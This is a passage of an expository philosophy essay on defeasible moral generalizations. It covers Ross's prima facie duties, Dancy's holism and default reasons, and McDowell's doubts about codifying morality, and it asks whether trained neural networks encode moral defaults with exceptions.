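# Defeasible moral generalizations and whether trained networks encode them

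## The question: moral rules that have exceptions

A defeasible moral generalization is a general moral claim, such as "lying is wrong", that has exceptions nobody could list in full but still explains why the acts it covers are right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether any such claims exist, as part of a longer dispute about how far morality rests on principles. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross took an influential middle position in that dispute in 1930, and Mark Lance and Margaret Little developed a theory of defeasible generalizations in the 2000s. The question now also arises for trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chat assistants, because they often classify a type of act as wrong by default but excusable in some contexts, although nobody has given them a complete list of the exceptions.

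### Two kinds of exception

Most people think it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Lies are also accepted in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and are free to betray them. A player who assures her neighbour that her army will stay where it is, while she plans to invade him, has lied, but nobody at the table has a moral complaint.

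Both lies are exceptions to "lying is wrong", but they seem to be exceptions in different ways. A contributory reason (many philosophers say "pro tanto reason") is a consideration that counts for or against an act without settling whether to do it. The overall verdict is what one ought to do once everything relevant is considered. At the murderer's door, on the usual reading, the fact that an answer would be a lie still counts against giving it, but the victim's life counts for more. Philosophers say a reason is outweighed when, as here, it keeps its force but a stronger reason overrides it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains outweighing with the same pair of considerations, a lie and a saved life.

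Outweighing is a poor explanation of why lying is permissible in Diplomacy. Winning a board game is not important enough to justify deceiving a friend, so if the lie counted against the move as it usually does, the move would be wrong. It is more natural to think that the usual reason against lying is absent. Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, takes this view of a Taiwanese card game called Bluffing. He holds that a lie told during play is not wrong and has no wrong-making aspect for something else to outweigh.

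Suppose, as a simplification, that a lie counts 3 against an act and saving a life counts 10 in its favour. When someone lies to a murderer at the door to save a life, the lie still contributes minus 3, and the total is plus 7. In the game Diplomacy, a lie contributes 0. Väyrynen (2023) points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that real reasons may not combine by addition, and it is disputed whether any formula covers how they combine. But the important difference is between a lie that still counts against the act but is outweighed and a lie that doesn't count against it at all.

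A defeater, which Väyrynen calls a "disabler", is a fact that stops a consideration from being the reason it would otherwise be. In his example of duress, my promise to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if you forced me to promise. In Diplomacy, the players' agreement to a game of deceit defeats the usual reason not to lie. An enabler is a fact that must be present for a consideration to be a reason, but is not part of that reason. For instance, a promise may give me a reason to act only if the promised act is permissible. For lying, a plausible enabler is that the hearer is entitled to take the speaker at her word, and one could equally describe Diplomacy as a case where this enabler is missing. Anyone who accepts either description accepts an instance of holism about reasons, the thesis that a reason in one context may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

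Philosophers disagree about how to classify both cases. Lance and Little (2006), in *Defending Moral Particularism*, put lies told to Nazi guards in the same class as lies told in Diplomacy, because one does not owe such people the truth. The murderer at the door looks much like the guard, so if they are right about the guard, lying to the murderer has no wrongness to be outweighed. Robert Audi takes the opposite view of lying in games. In *Ethical Generality and Moral Judgment* (2006), he considers a game about contraband, where the whole point is to lie and get away with it, and argues that the agreement to play overrides the duty not to lie for the entire game at once. He thinks this is why no single lie seems to need an excuse. He adds that a bystander who knew nothing of the game, asked about the contraband and cared about the answer would still have a claim to the truth.

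Audi's bystander case does not decide between the two accounts, because both predict that lying to someone who has agreed to nothing is objectionable. The players' agreement is harder for Audi to explain. It takes away the other players' ground for complaint, as a defeater does, and it hardly gives a player a reason to lie that could outweigh the reason against lying.

There is also a rough test for whether an outweighed reason still counts. We accept the pain of an injection for the sake of the medicine, but we would switch at once to a painless version that worked as well, which shows that the pain still counted. Applied to the murderer, the test asks whether it would be better to send him away without a lie, if that worked just as well and had no other drawbacks. For people who answer yes, the lie still carries some weight. A Diplomacy player has no such preference for winning honestly.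 Lance and Little discuss the test and concede that examples of this sort can be read either way, depending on one's moral outlook. The examples therefore illustrate the difference between two kinds of exception without proving that both exist. Someone who classifies the murderer case differently can substitute a trivial broken promise, such as my failing to meet you for lunch because I stopped to help at a road accident.

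### Principles that explain and principles that guide

Väyrynen distinguishes two roles that a moral principle such as "Lying is wrong" could play. A principle is a standard if it explains why acts are right or wrong. It is a guide if conscientious people act well more reliably with its help than without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but is useless for deciding what to buy. "Keep a diversified portfolio" is good advice, though it does not define success.

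A guide may be simple, may sometimes mislead, and may take judgment to apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "no vehicles in the park" is a good rule, but someone still has to judge whether it excludes a jeep mounted as a war memorial.

Standards must meet stricter conditions. A standard must cover acts that nobody has performed yet, so a summary of past lies that turned out badly is not enough. It must also have content. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, "murder is wrong" is true but tells us nothing. Finally, it must pick out the features that matter. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds in which they occur, differ in some non-moral way. It follows that for any right act there is a true generalization of the form "every act exactly like this one, in a world exactly like this one, is right". Nobody on either side of the dispute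 counts that as a principle, because the description includes every detail, even whether the act took place east of Hollywood, and so does not explain why the act is right.

The dispute about defeasible generalizations is mainly about what standard they have to meet. Almost everyone agrees that "lying is wrong" is useful advice to a child. The disagreement is over whether it can explain why a particular lie was wrong, given that some other lie was not.

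### Three positions

Generalism is the view that morality depends on principles. Particularists deny this, and some also hold that there are no true moral principles, or that we have no good evidence of any. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, came to defend the more cautious claim that morality does not depend on principles, even if it happens to follow patterns that one could write down.

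There are three ways to respond to the lying example. The first is to look for exceptionless principles, which hold in every possible case to which they apply. A strict absolutist says that lying is always wrong, even to the murderer at the door. A more moderate view makes the exceptionless claim about contributory reasons, so that lying always counts against an act but can be outweighed. This view can permit lying to the murderer, but it has trouble with Diplomacy, where lying does not seem to count against an act at all. Its defender can then write the exception into the rule, so that lying counts against an act except in games whose players have agreed to deceit. But exceptions tend to have exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of killing, which is wrong, except in self-defence, except where the self-defence is an overreaction, and so on with no obvious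 end. Whether the series does end is one of the points on which generalists and particularists disagree.

At the other extreme, one can give up on principles. The lie to your friend is then wrong because of the particular facts about that lie, and "lying is wrong" is at most a reminder that lies have often been wrong before. Väyrynen objects that this limits what we can learn from experience. If all I know is that a feature has often mattered in the past, I don't know whether or how it will matter in the next case, and it is hard to see how people who are not yet wise could judge reliably.

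The middle position treats "lying is wrong" as a defeasible generalization, one that is explanatory even though its exceptions are open-ended. Its defenders have to show that such a generalization is not empty, since "breaking promises is wrong, except when it is not" would be compatible with everything. *Challenging Moral Particularism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes Lance and Little's reply for the Diplomacy case. They argue that the lie is acceptable because the players consented to the game, and that such consent would make little sense if lying were not normally wrong. If they are right, understanding why the lie is acceptable requires knowing that lying is normally wrong.

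### McDowell: an outlook that no code captures

Particularists often name John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) as an inspiration. *Virtue and Reason* argues that no set of universal principles captures what a virtuous person knows about how to live. McDowell takes from Aristotle the thought that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle the code a person writes, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong. This happens even when she hasn't changed her mind, because her view never had the form of a universal rule. She has a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and in particular to which of the many facts in front of her is the one to act on. McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that judgments with no statable rule behind them could not be consistent. A pupil who has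 been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008, and no one can get him to admit a mistake. His earlier correct answers had not ruled this out. Even in arithmetic, where we can state the rule, going on in the same way depends on a shared human sense of what counts as the same. McDowell concludes that if this dependence does not make arithmetic irrational, it does not make moral judgment irrational either.

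McDowell's argument removes a reason for thinking that there must be a code, but it does not establish that there is none. For that, he relies largely on how implausible codification looks once the prejudice in its favour has gone. Speakers can see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar may have rules, so being able to see what a situation requires does not prove that there are no rules. The reasoning about arithmetic also applies to every concept we use, so it cannot show that morality is less principled than anything else.

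McDowell's remarks about learning are the most relevant to machines. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks a little about why, without ever stating a principle from which the right answers follow. The pupil then copes with new instances. McDowell thinks that supposing the pupil has worked out a hidden formula, as many people want to, only makes this more mysterious, because the pupil must then have guessed the formula from the same few instances. He explains it instead by common human nature and a shared form of life. A neural network has neither, though much of its training data is text that people wrote, and it too generalizes from examples to new cases.

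### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model first converts its input text into numbers, which then pass through a series of layers. In outline, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and sends the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's internal activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. The last layer of a language model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. In a network built only to classify acts, it could output one probability for "wrong" and another for "not wrong".

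The weights usually start random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program then gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers first train a large language model, which has billions of weights, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train it further on sample answers or on ratings of its own answers.

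Nobody programs a trained network with the rule "lying is wrong, except in games of deceit". Developers may write a document about how a model should behave, but it affects the model only as training material or as part of the input, and its sentences don't become instructions in the program. Training produces a very large set of numbers that gave acceptable outputs on the training examples, and nobody can tell by looking through them what rule, if any, they encode.

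Suppose a network labels a lie to a colleague "wrong" but labels both the lie to the murderer and the lie in Diplomacy "not wrong". We cannot tell from the labels alone how the network produced them, because very different internal workings could give the same three answers. The word "Diplomacy" might merely push the output towards "not wrong", and would also do so in a sentence about lying to an ambassador. Some activation might represent the lie as counting against the act in all three cases, with a larger contribution from the rescued life outweighing it in the murderer case. Or an activation that represents the agreement to play might prevent the lie from counting against the act at all, as a defeater would.

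Does the behaviour of such a network show a real default, one that carries over to new cases and gives way in the right circumstances, or only a large set of verdicts that resemble its examples? If there is a default, does the network encode it, that is, hold it in an internal state that it uses to produce its output? If so, would the network's billions of weights, a finite list that anyone with the file can copy, be a codification of the kind that McDowell thought impossible?

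## Ross: duties that always count and can be outweighed

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across a serious accident. You can help the victims only by breaking your promise. Almost everyone thinks you should stop and help. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, uses a case like this to ask what makes right acts right, and he rejects two simple answers. One is Kant's view that duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth have no exceptions in favour of duties such as relieving distress, which would mean you had to keep your appointment. The other is that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so that the promise matters only through its consequences. Ross calls this view "ideal utilitarianism" and takes G. E. Moore as its main defender. Ross thinks you have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to relieve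 distress, and that in this case relieving distress is more of a duty.

Moore and Ross agree that you should help the victims, so Ross needs a case where they disagree. He supposes that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. On Moore's view you must break the promise. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify that. A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. If each effect is worth 50 units, keeping the promise yields 1,050 and breaking it only 951. But if the immediate benefit of breaking the promise were 1,101, breaking it would yield 1,051 after the loss of trust, and the utilitarian would again have to break a promise for one extra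 unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, yet the promise still seems to bind.

The utilitarian's best reply may be to count promise-breaking as bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) presents this reply as compelling. But a utilitarian who gives it concedes that a promise counts for its own sake, which is all that Ross's account of exceptions requires.

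### What a prima facie duty is

Ross calls keeping the appointment a prima facie duty. He means that it is an act of a certain kind, the keeping of a promise, and would therefore be your actual duty if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. You would have had to meet your friend if nothing else had been at stake.

Ross apologizes for the name "prima facie duty". "Duty" is misleading because, once the accident has happened, meeting your friend is not your duty. "Prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", which suggests an appearance that may be an illusion, but Ross means an objective fact about the situation that is still there after you have thought about it carefully. He considered "claim", which his colleague H. A. Prichard had suggested, since your friend does have a claim on you. But "claim" describes the matter from your friend's side, and it doesn't fit duties to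 improve yourself, because your own character can hardly have a claim on you.

The term "contributory reason" comes closer to what Ross wanted. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, suggest that his list of duties can be read as a classification of moral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this reading is controversial, but the entry also quotes a later book in which Ross himself says that having made a promise is a reason to keep it.

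An outweighed duty still affects what you should feel and do. Ross thinks that when you break the appointment to help the victims, you rightly feel some compunction, though not shame or repentance, and you have a duty to make it up to your friend somehow. If the accident had cancelled the promise, it would be hard to see what you had to make up for.

Ross calls an act's tendency to be right "parti-resultant" because it depends on one component of the act's nature. He calls its being right on the whole "toti-resultant" because that depends on the act's whole nature. Breaking a promise in order to help at an accident tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Ross compares this with gravity. A body attracted by another tends to move towards it, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it, and the law of gravitation still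 holds when other forces are stronger. He adds that the comparison is imperfect, because having been promised does not cause an act to tend to be right. The connection is more like the one between the properties of a geometrical figure.

### The list, and why lying is not on it

Ross first lists seven prima facie duties, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
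| Fidelity | A promise you have made, explicitly or by implication |
| Reparation | A wrong you have done |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done for you |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit |
| Beneficence | The fact that you could make others better off |
| Self-improvement | The fact that you could improve your own virtue or intelligence |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that an act would injure others |

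A few pages later, Ross shortens his list of duties. He argues that self-improvement and beneficence rest on the same ground, because virtue and knowledge are equally good whoever has them. Happiness in proportion to merit is also a good, so the duty of justice becomes part of the duty to produce as much good as possible. This leaves fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence.

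Ross explains the wrongness of lying through other duties, without a separate duty not to lie. He thinks a lie is prima facie wrong because it usually injures the person who hears it and because it breaks an implicit promise, made by entering into conversation, to say what one really thinks. McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) draws out a consequence that Ross did not discuss. In Cheat, a card game in which players have to lie, the players have openly cancelled the implicit promise, and a parent who plays it with her children arguably does them no harm. Neither reason applies, so nothing counts against lying in the game.

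The same reasoning lets Ross agree that a lie told in a game of Diplomacy does not count against an act at all, without admitting any exception to his basic principles. For him, "Lying is wrong" is a derivative generalization. Lying normally counts against an act, but only because it is normally a breach of faith or an injury, and those always count. Some other derivative duties also always count, such as McNaughton's example of paying one's debts, because nobody is in debt without having promised, at least implicitly, to repay.

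This treatment of Diplomacy depends on Ross being right about why lying is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he may not be. Some lies benefit the hearer and injure no one, but still seem objectionable because they bypass the hearer's will. The implicit promise may not explain this either, because Ross thinks of keeping a promise as giving someone pleasure or satisfaction, and pleasure is not why a teacher owes a student an honest assessment of their work. If truthfulness belongs on the list as a basic duty, lying always counts against an act, and a defender of Ross needs another explanation of Diplomacy.

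### Weights, and what is wrong with them

Ross says the right act is the one, among those open to you, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that your promise to meet your friend has a weight of 5 and relieving the victims has a weight of 40. Stopping to help has a balance of plus 35 (40 for the relief minus 5 for the broken promise), and going on to meet your friend has a balance of minus 35 (5 for the promise minus 40 for leaving the victims), so you should stop. Now suppose an ambulance crew is already at work and your help would add only 2. The promise still weighs 5, so stopping has a balance of minus 3 and meeting your friend has a balance of plus 3, and you should keep your promise.

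Ross's definition also has a gap when the two weights are equal. Neither act then has the greatest balance, so the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Ross should have required only a balance at least as great as that of any alternative.

Ross would accept the general structure of this model, in which each feature counts in its own direction, a feature that loses still counts, and the verdict depends on all of them. He would reject most of the rest. He would deny that promises have a standard weight of 5, because some are solemn and some are casual, and he thinks there are no general rules for estimating how stringent a duty is. He does make some rough comparisons: the duty not to harm people is generally more stringent than the duty to benefit them, and the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are highly stringent. These comparisons don't give a fixed ranking, since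 any of these duties can lose to another in some circumstances.

Ross also gives no unit for comparing the strength of the duty to keep a promise with that of the duty to relieve someone's distress, and no formula for reaching a verdict from their weights. His figures of 1,000 and 1,001 units measure the good that acts produce, and he adds in a note that such amounts are definite although we cannot measure them accurately. He compares judging that an act is right with judging that a poem is beautiful. A poem may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, but nobody works out how beautiful it is as a whole by logical reasoning from its separate merits and defects.

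Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, warns against assuming that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from its features. A reader may make this assumption about duties even without assigning them numbers. Many ordinary things are not additive in this way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful as a pair although either alone is of limited use.

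On one interpretation of Ross, his own duties might combine without adding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Phillips reads gratitude, fidelity and reparation as intensifiers. You have some reason to benefit anyone, and you have a stronger reason to benefit someone who once helped you. One could represent this as multiplication, say by 1.5. If your reason to give a stranger some benefit has weight 10, your reason to give your benefactor the same benefit has weight 15. For a larger benefit, the weight might rise from 100 to 150. Gratitude increases the weight by 5 in the first case and by 50 in the second, so it has no fixed weight of its own to include in a sum.

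The mistake matters because philosophers often test whether a feature is morally relevant by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature, which Kagan calls a contrast argument. Suppose you could give either a stranger or your benefactor something that is useless to both. On the intensifier reading, the weight is zero in each case, and gratitude makes no difference. Someone who assumed that duties add would conclude that gratitude never matters, although it makes a difference of 50 in the larger case above. Ross's phrase "greatest balance" allows addition but doesn't require it.

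### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

Ross thinks we know the general duties but can only have opinions about what to do in a particular case. He holds that it is self-evident that keeping a promise is prima facie right. By this he means that someone who is mature enough and has thought about it enough can see that it is true without proof, though it may not be obvious to everyone or at first.

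Ross thinks we reach the principle through particular acts. A child finds that two matches and two more make four matches, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Similarly, we first see that a particular act is prima facie right because it would fulfil a particular promise, then see the same about another promise, and at last understand that this belongs to the nature of keeping any promise. McDowell also starts from particular instances, but he denies that the pupil ends up with a principle. Ross thinks the pupil does acquire one, though only about what counts for or against an act.

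Overall verdicts are not self-evident, because almost any act will eventually help or harm many people in ways we cannot foresee, so we never know everything that counts for or against it. Even if we knew exactly how much an act would benefit our benefactors and harm other people, we could not deduce from the principles whether it was right on the whole. Ross therefore calls a verdict a probable opinion and thinks we are partly lucky when we do the right thing. Careful reflection still makes us more likely to do it, just as planning makes us more likely to secure our own advantage. For the final step he borrows Aristotle's phrase "the decision rests with perception". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross (1877—1971)* explains that Aristotle used it for situations where it is unclear which response is neither too much nor too little, so that a person of good character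 has to rely on judgment.

Ross probably draws too sharp a contrast between certain principles and uncertain verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he wavers over justice. Within fifteen pages, he lists it as a duty, reclassifies it as a good to be promoted, and then seems to treat it as a duty again. This makes it hard for him to claim certainty about which duties belong on the list. Some verdicts also seem about as certain as any principle, such as the verdict that someone who passes a drowning child on the way to see a student during office hours should save the child. These examples weaken Ross's claim to certainty more than his division between what counts and what one ought to do. He could keep the division and admit that he is fallible about both.

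### Where the exceptions arise

Ross is a generalist about what counts for or against an act. He compares prima facie rightness to a property of triangles. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever its area or the size of its third angle, and an act that keeps a promise is likewise prima facie right whatever else is true of it. Ross is close to the particularists about verdicts, because he holds that no act is necessarily right on the whole just because it fits some general description. "Keep your promises" therefore has exceptions only when it is read as a rule about what to do, rather than as a statement about what counts.

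*Particularism for Generalists* (Drake 2021) describes Ross as both a holist and a generalist, citing Ross's remark that an act is one's duty in virtue of its whole nature. But that remark concerns whether an act is one's duty overall, while holism about reasons concerns which features count for or against it. Ross's comparison with the triangle commits him to denying holism for his basic duties. He can accept something like holism for derivative considerations such as lying, which counts against an act only when the act is also an injury or a breach of faith.

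Ross's basic principles therefore have no exceptions, so they are not defeasible generalizations. They state only what counts for or against an act. Ross explains exceptions to everyday rules as cases where one basic principle outweighs another or where the usual basis for a derivative duty is missing.

Ross's contemporary W. A. Pickard-Cambridge tested whether promises always count. In one of his cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man promises to put a new string on a friend's violin by the next afternoon, but before he does, the friend falls ill and will never be able to play again. The promise no longer seems to bind him at all. Ross replies that we must interpret promises with common sense. On his reading, both men took for granted that the promise would lapse if the violin became useless to its owner, so there is nothing left to keep. This saves the principle only by building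 the exception into what was promised. If Ross could answer every awkward case this way, the principle would be safe from counterexamples mainly because "promise" had come to mean "promise that still binds". Dancy later objected more generally that the force of a duty can vanish or even reverse.

### An arbitrary list?

The philosopher H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that our obligations are not just a collection of unrelated duties. If Ross has merely listed some common duties and called them self-evident, he seems to have no reason for choosing those duties over others, and no argument to offer someone who disagrees.

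Ross replies that Moore is in no better position, because Moore's list of goods comes from reflection on what we really think, just as Ross's list of duties does. He also sees no reason to assume in advance that every duty has the same ground. Sometimes you ought to do something because you promised to, and sometimes because you wronged someone. If neither reason reduces to the other, a theory that merges them is false, even though it is simpler.

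McNaughton adds that the distinction between basic and derivative duties gives critics a way to challenge Ross's list. They can argue that one item is a special case of another, as Ross does with justice, or that a duty he left out cannot be derived from the rest, as defenders of truthfulness do. Ross derives the duty to obey the law, for example, from gratitude for what one's country has provided, an implicit promise made by living there, and the general good that laws do. Under a very bad government, the last of these sources disappears, and the duty is weaker.

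So the list is not arbitrary, although McNaughton concedes that it has no deeper unity. He considers Ross's division between duties that rest on one's own past acts and those that rest on other people's. This division leaves room for a duty of revenge, because other people's past acts include injuries as well as favours, and it does not explain why there is no such duty. McNaughton also compares the list to Euclid's geometry, which is systematic even though it has five axioms. But unlike Euclid's axioms, which together prove theorems about particular figures, Ross's duties do not together prove a verdict about any particular act.

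### Guidance without a ranking

John Rawls objected in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception", because rational discussion ends when the principles conflict. A person who must choose between keeping a promise and helping injured people already knows, without Ross's help, that both matter, and she wants to know which matters more.

Ross replies in part that his rivals have the same problem. Moore recognizes several goods, so he has to judge, without a principle, whether some amount of knowledge is better than some amount of pleasure. Someone who counts only pleasure avoids that comparison but cannot trace an act's effects on everyone's pleasure. In Rawls's theory, by contrast, basic rights always take priority over a just distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this ranking would make a trivial violation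 of someone's rights wrong even if it brought an enormous benefit to the worst off.

Ross's view also gives more guidance than the objection suggests. McNaughton points out that if fidelity is distinct from beneficence, we should keep a promise when breaking it would do equal good, and break it only when doing so would do enough extra good to outweigh the promise. The same reasoning explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save another. The lives roughly balance, so the duty not to harm decides the matter. McNaughton gets these results without ranking any duties. He also considers a stronger view on which very serious harms, such as killing an innocent child, outweigh any amount of good. This would come close to an absolute prohibition, though any good the killing did would still count in its favour.

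Ross offers no way to settle a dispute between two careful people who agree about every consideration in a case but weigh them differently. Each can describe the case more fully or compare it with others, but no further principle will show that one of them has made a mistake. Programmers have since tried to fill this gap with systems that learn from examples how to rank prima facie duties. Ross would have expected any such ranking to fail in some new case, because how stringent a duty is depends on the circumstances.

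## Dancy: default reasons without principles

Ross held that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act whatever else is true of it. Jonathan Dancy thinks this is false of promises and of everything else on Ross's list. He calls Ross's view atomism, the thesis that a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason in the same direction wherever it occurs. He defends the opposing view, holism about reasons, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

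### Reasons that vanish or reverse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces holism with the example of a funny remark. A remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive, and in other company may be a reason to keep quiet. In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Cullity names enjoyment as the particularists' leading example. If you would enjoy an evening at the pub, that is a reason for you to go and for me to help you get there. But if a man would enjoy humiliating someone, his enjoyment does not count in favour of letting him do it, and seems to count against it.

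Ross could explain why lying in the game Diplomacy doesn't count against an act, because he derived the wrongness of lying from other duties. He can't explain exceptions to beneficence this way, because it is one of his basic duties. He could say instead that a torturer's pleasure still counts in favour of the act but that the victim's suffering outweighs it. But then, if two torturers caused the same suffering, the one who enjoyed it would be acting slightly less badly, whereas most people think he would be acting worse.

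Dancy also compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Hardly anyone would insist that its looking red is still a weak reason to believe it is red. Dancy sees no grounds for expecting reasons for action to be more rigid.

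One of his weaker examples is a game called Contraband. He claims that in this game, a statement's being a lie becomes a reason to make it, because the game is no fun without plenty of lying. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, reply that the reason to tell a particular lie is that it will help you win or make the game more fun, and some lies do neither. They seem to be right that the usual reason against lying has not become a reason for it. Like Lance and Little, they think that it only disappears in games of this sort.

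An atomist can accept all these cases and say that Dancy has described the reasons incompletely. On this view, which Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp have defended in different forms, the full reason to go to the pub was that you would enjoy it innocently, and innocent enjoyment is always a reason. Dancy replies by separating a reason from the conditions under which it is a reason. Your reason to meet me for lunch is that you promised. The promise gives you a reason only if you can get there, but your ability to get there is not part of the reason.

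Cullity supports this separation with an example about explanation. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the grape harvest. If they had flowered early this year, the birds would have done less damage to the grapes. It doesn't follow that the trees' failure to flower early belongs in an explanation of the damage, because nobody expected them to. Similarly, you would have had no reason to go to the pub if your enjoyment had been malicious, but it doesn't follow that "and it would not be malicious" is part of your reason. Also, if a reason includes everything that bears on whether it counts, as the atomist holds, the same reason will hardly ever recur, and it becomes doubtful that anyone acts on such a reason.

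### Cosmic accidents

Holism is a claim about what is possible. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, explains this by comparing two pacifists. One thinks every war is wrong in the circumstances that actually prevail, and the other thinks any war would be wrong in any circumstances. A holist can accept a claim like the first pacifist's, that a reason happens never to vary, but she holds that it could have varied.

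Dancy infers that moral thought does not depend on principles. If the rest of the situation determines whether a promise counts, knowing that promises counted in earlier cases does not settle whether this one does, so a competent person has to look at the case in front of her. Dancy has mentioned neural networks as a model of how she might do it. He thinks morality does not need features that always count the same way, and that theories built from such features are "left looking rather peculiar" (quoted in Hicks 2014, *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*).

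McKeever and Ridge deny that this follows, as does Väyrynen, because a principle can mention the defeaters. Suppose that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is malicious, and that this is the only exception. Holism is then true of pleasure, but a single short principle covers every case. McKeever and Ridge think that Kant held a view of this kind about happiness. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Kant would then be a holist about happiness who also firmly believed in moral principles.

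Dancy answers that holism may be consistent with such principles but would make them "cosmic accidents". If context determines whether pleasure counts, nothing guarantees that the contexts where it counts will form a pattern that anyone could state. Such a pattern might exist by luck, but it would be odd for moral philosophers to spend their time looking for one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, generalists reply that whether a principle is an accident depends on why it is true. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, the principle about pleasure is no more accidental than the principle that triangles have three sides.

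Väyrynen's less drastic example is a promise extracted by manipulation, which gives no reason to keep it. He thinks there is an explanation for this, perhaps that keeping such a promise is not an exercise of fidelity. The explanation would also cover kinds of manipulation that nobody has yet invented. So to show that principles would be accidents, Dancy has to show that the defeaters of a reason have no common explanation, and holism doesn't imply that. Generalists have shown that a principle with defeaters could be more than an accident, but not that morality contains enough such principles. The examples therefore count against Ross's atomism much more than against principles.

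Selim Berker raised a further difficulty in 2007. Particularists usually deny that any finite formula can derive the verdict from all the reasons in a situation and their directions, meaning whether each counts for or against an act. Berker argues that without such a formula we no longer know what it means to say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, and that accepting one would commit particularists to many exceptionless principles. Ross has no formula either, but he can say that a promise counts in favour of an act in the sense that keeping it would be your duty if nothing else mattered. Dancy can't say this so easily, since on his view it is unclear what a promise would do without any context. He could say it if some reasons had a direction to start with.

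### Pain and shoelace colour

Particularists have accepted a wide range of features as possible reasons. Margaret Little wrote that any feature, even the colour of a shoelace or the day of the week, may matter morally given a rich enough story. Dancy wrote that there is no limit to the number of properties that can sometimes be important.

A utilitarian could agree with both of them, because red shoelaces might provoke a fight, and fights cause pain. A follower of Kant could agree too, because you might have promised to wear red shoelaces. In both cases the colour matters only because of something else. McKeever and Ridge think Little must mean something stronger, that the colour could itself be a reason, as pain is. They complain that particularists never give a convincing example of this. If particularists are right about it, pain and shoelace colour seem to be on a par, since each is a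 reason in some contexts and not in others. McKeever and Ridge call this flattening the moral landscape.

Hicks replies that a particularist need not grant that everything is a reason somewhere. This doesn't follow from holism, the claim that whatever is a reason in one context may behave differently in another, or from denying that there are true principles. Even if infinitely many facts bear on whether pain counts against an act, shoelace colour may not be one of them, just as the infinite list of even numbers leaves out 3. Hicks adds that a particularist may agree with a utilitarian that some features matter only by way of others.

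This answers the shoelace example, but Lance and Little had already stated the worry in a form that is harder to answer. Killing and healing both matter morally, and a holist thinks that either can count for an act, against it or not at all. Holism by itself then implies that killing is no more closely connected with wrongness than healing is. Most particularists have wanted to avoid this charge of flatness, but Alan Thomas accepted it in *Practical Reasoning and Normative Relevance* (2007), arguing that it is no objection to particularism.

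### Reasons that arrive switched on

Dancy's solution is that some considerations are default reasons, which "arrive switched on" and count as reasons unless circumstances switch them off. Other considerations count as reasons only in a suitable context. For example, the fact that an act would cause pain is by default a reason against it, while shoelace colour is by default no reason for or against an act.

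A fact can be a default reason for an act or against it, but not both. Lance and Little suggest that pain can count in favour of an athletic feat when enduring it is part of the achievement. If so, something about the feat has to explain why the pain counts in its favour, whereas the pain of a burn counts against causing the burn without any special explanation. Similarly, killing is by default a reason against an act, while healing is by default a reason for one.

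Dancy is making the metaphysical claim that when pain counts against an act, it does so because of what pain is. This is different from claiming that pain usually counts against an act, or that we would be wise to assume so. Dancy's claim would restore the difference between pain and shoelace colour without making pain an invariable reason of the kind Ross believed in.

### How the distinction collapses

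The metaphor of "arriving" is puzzling for a holist, who thinks that no reason occurs without a context. McKeever and Ridge replace it with terms that Dancy already uses. They propose that default reasons differ from other reasons in needing no enabler.

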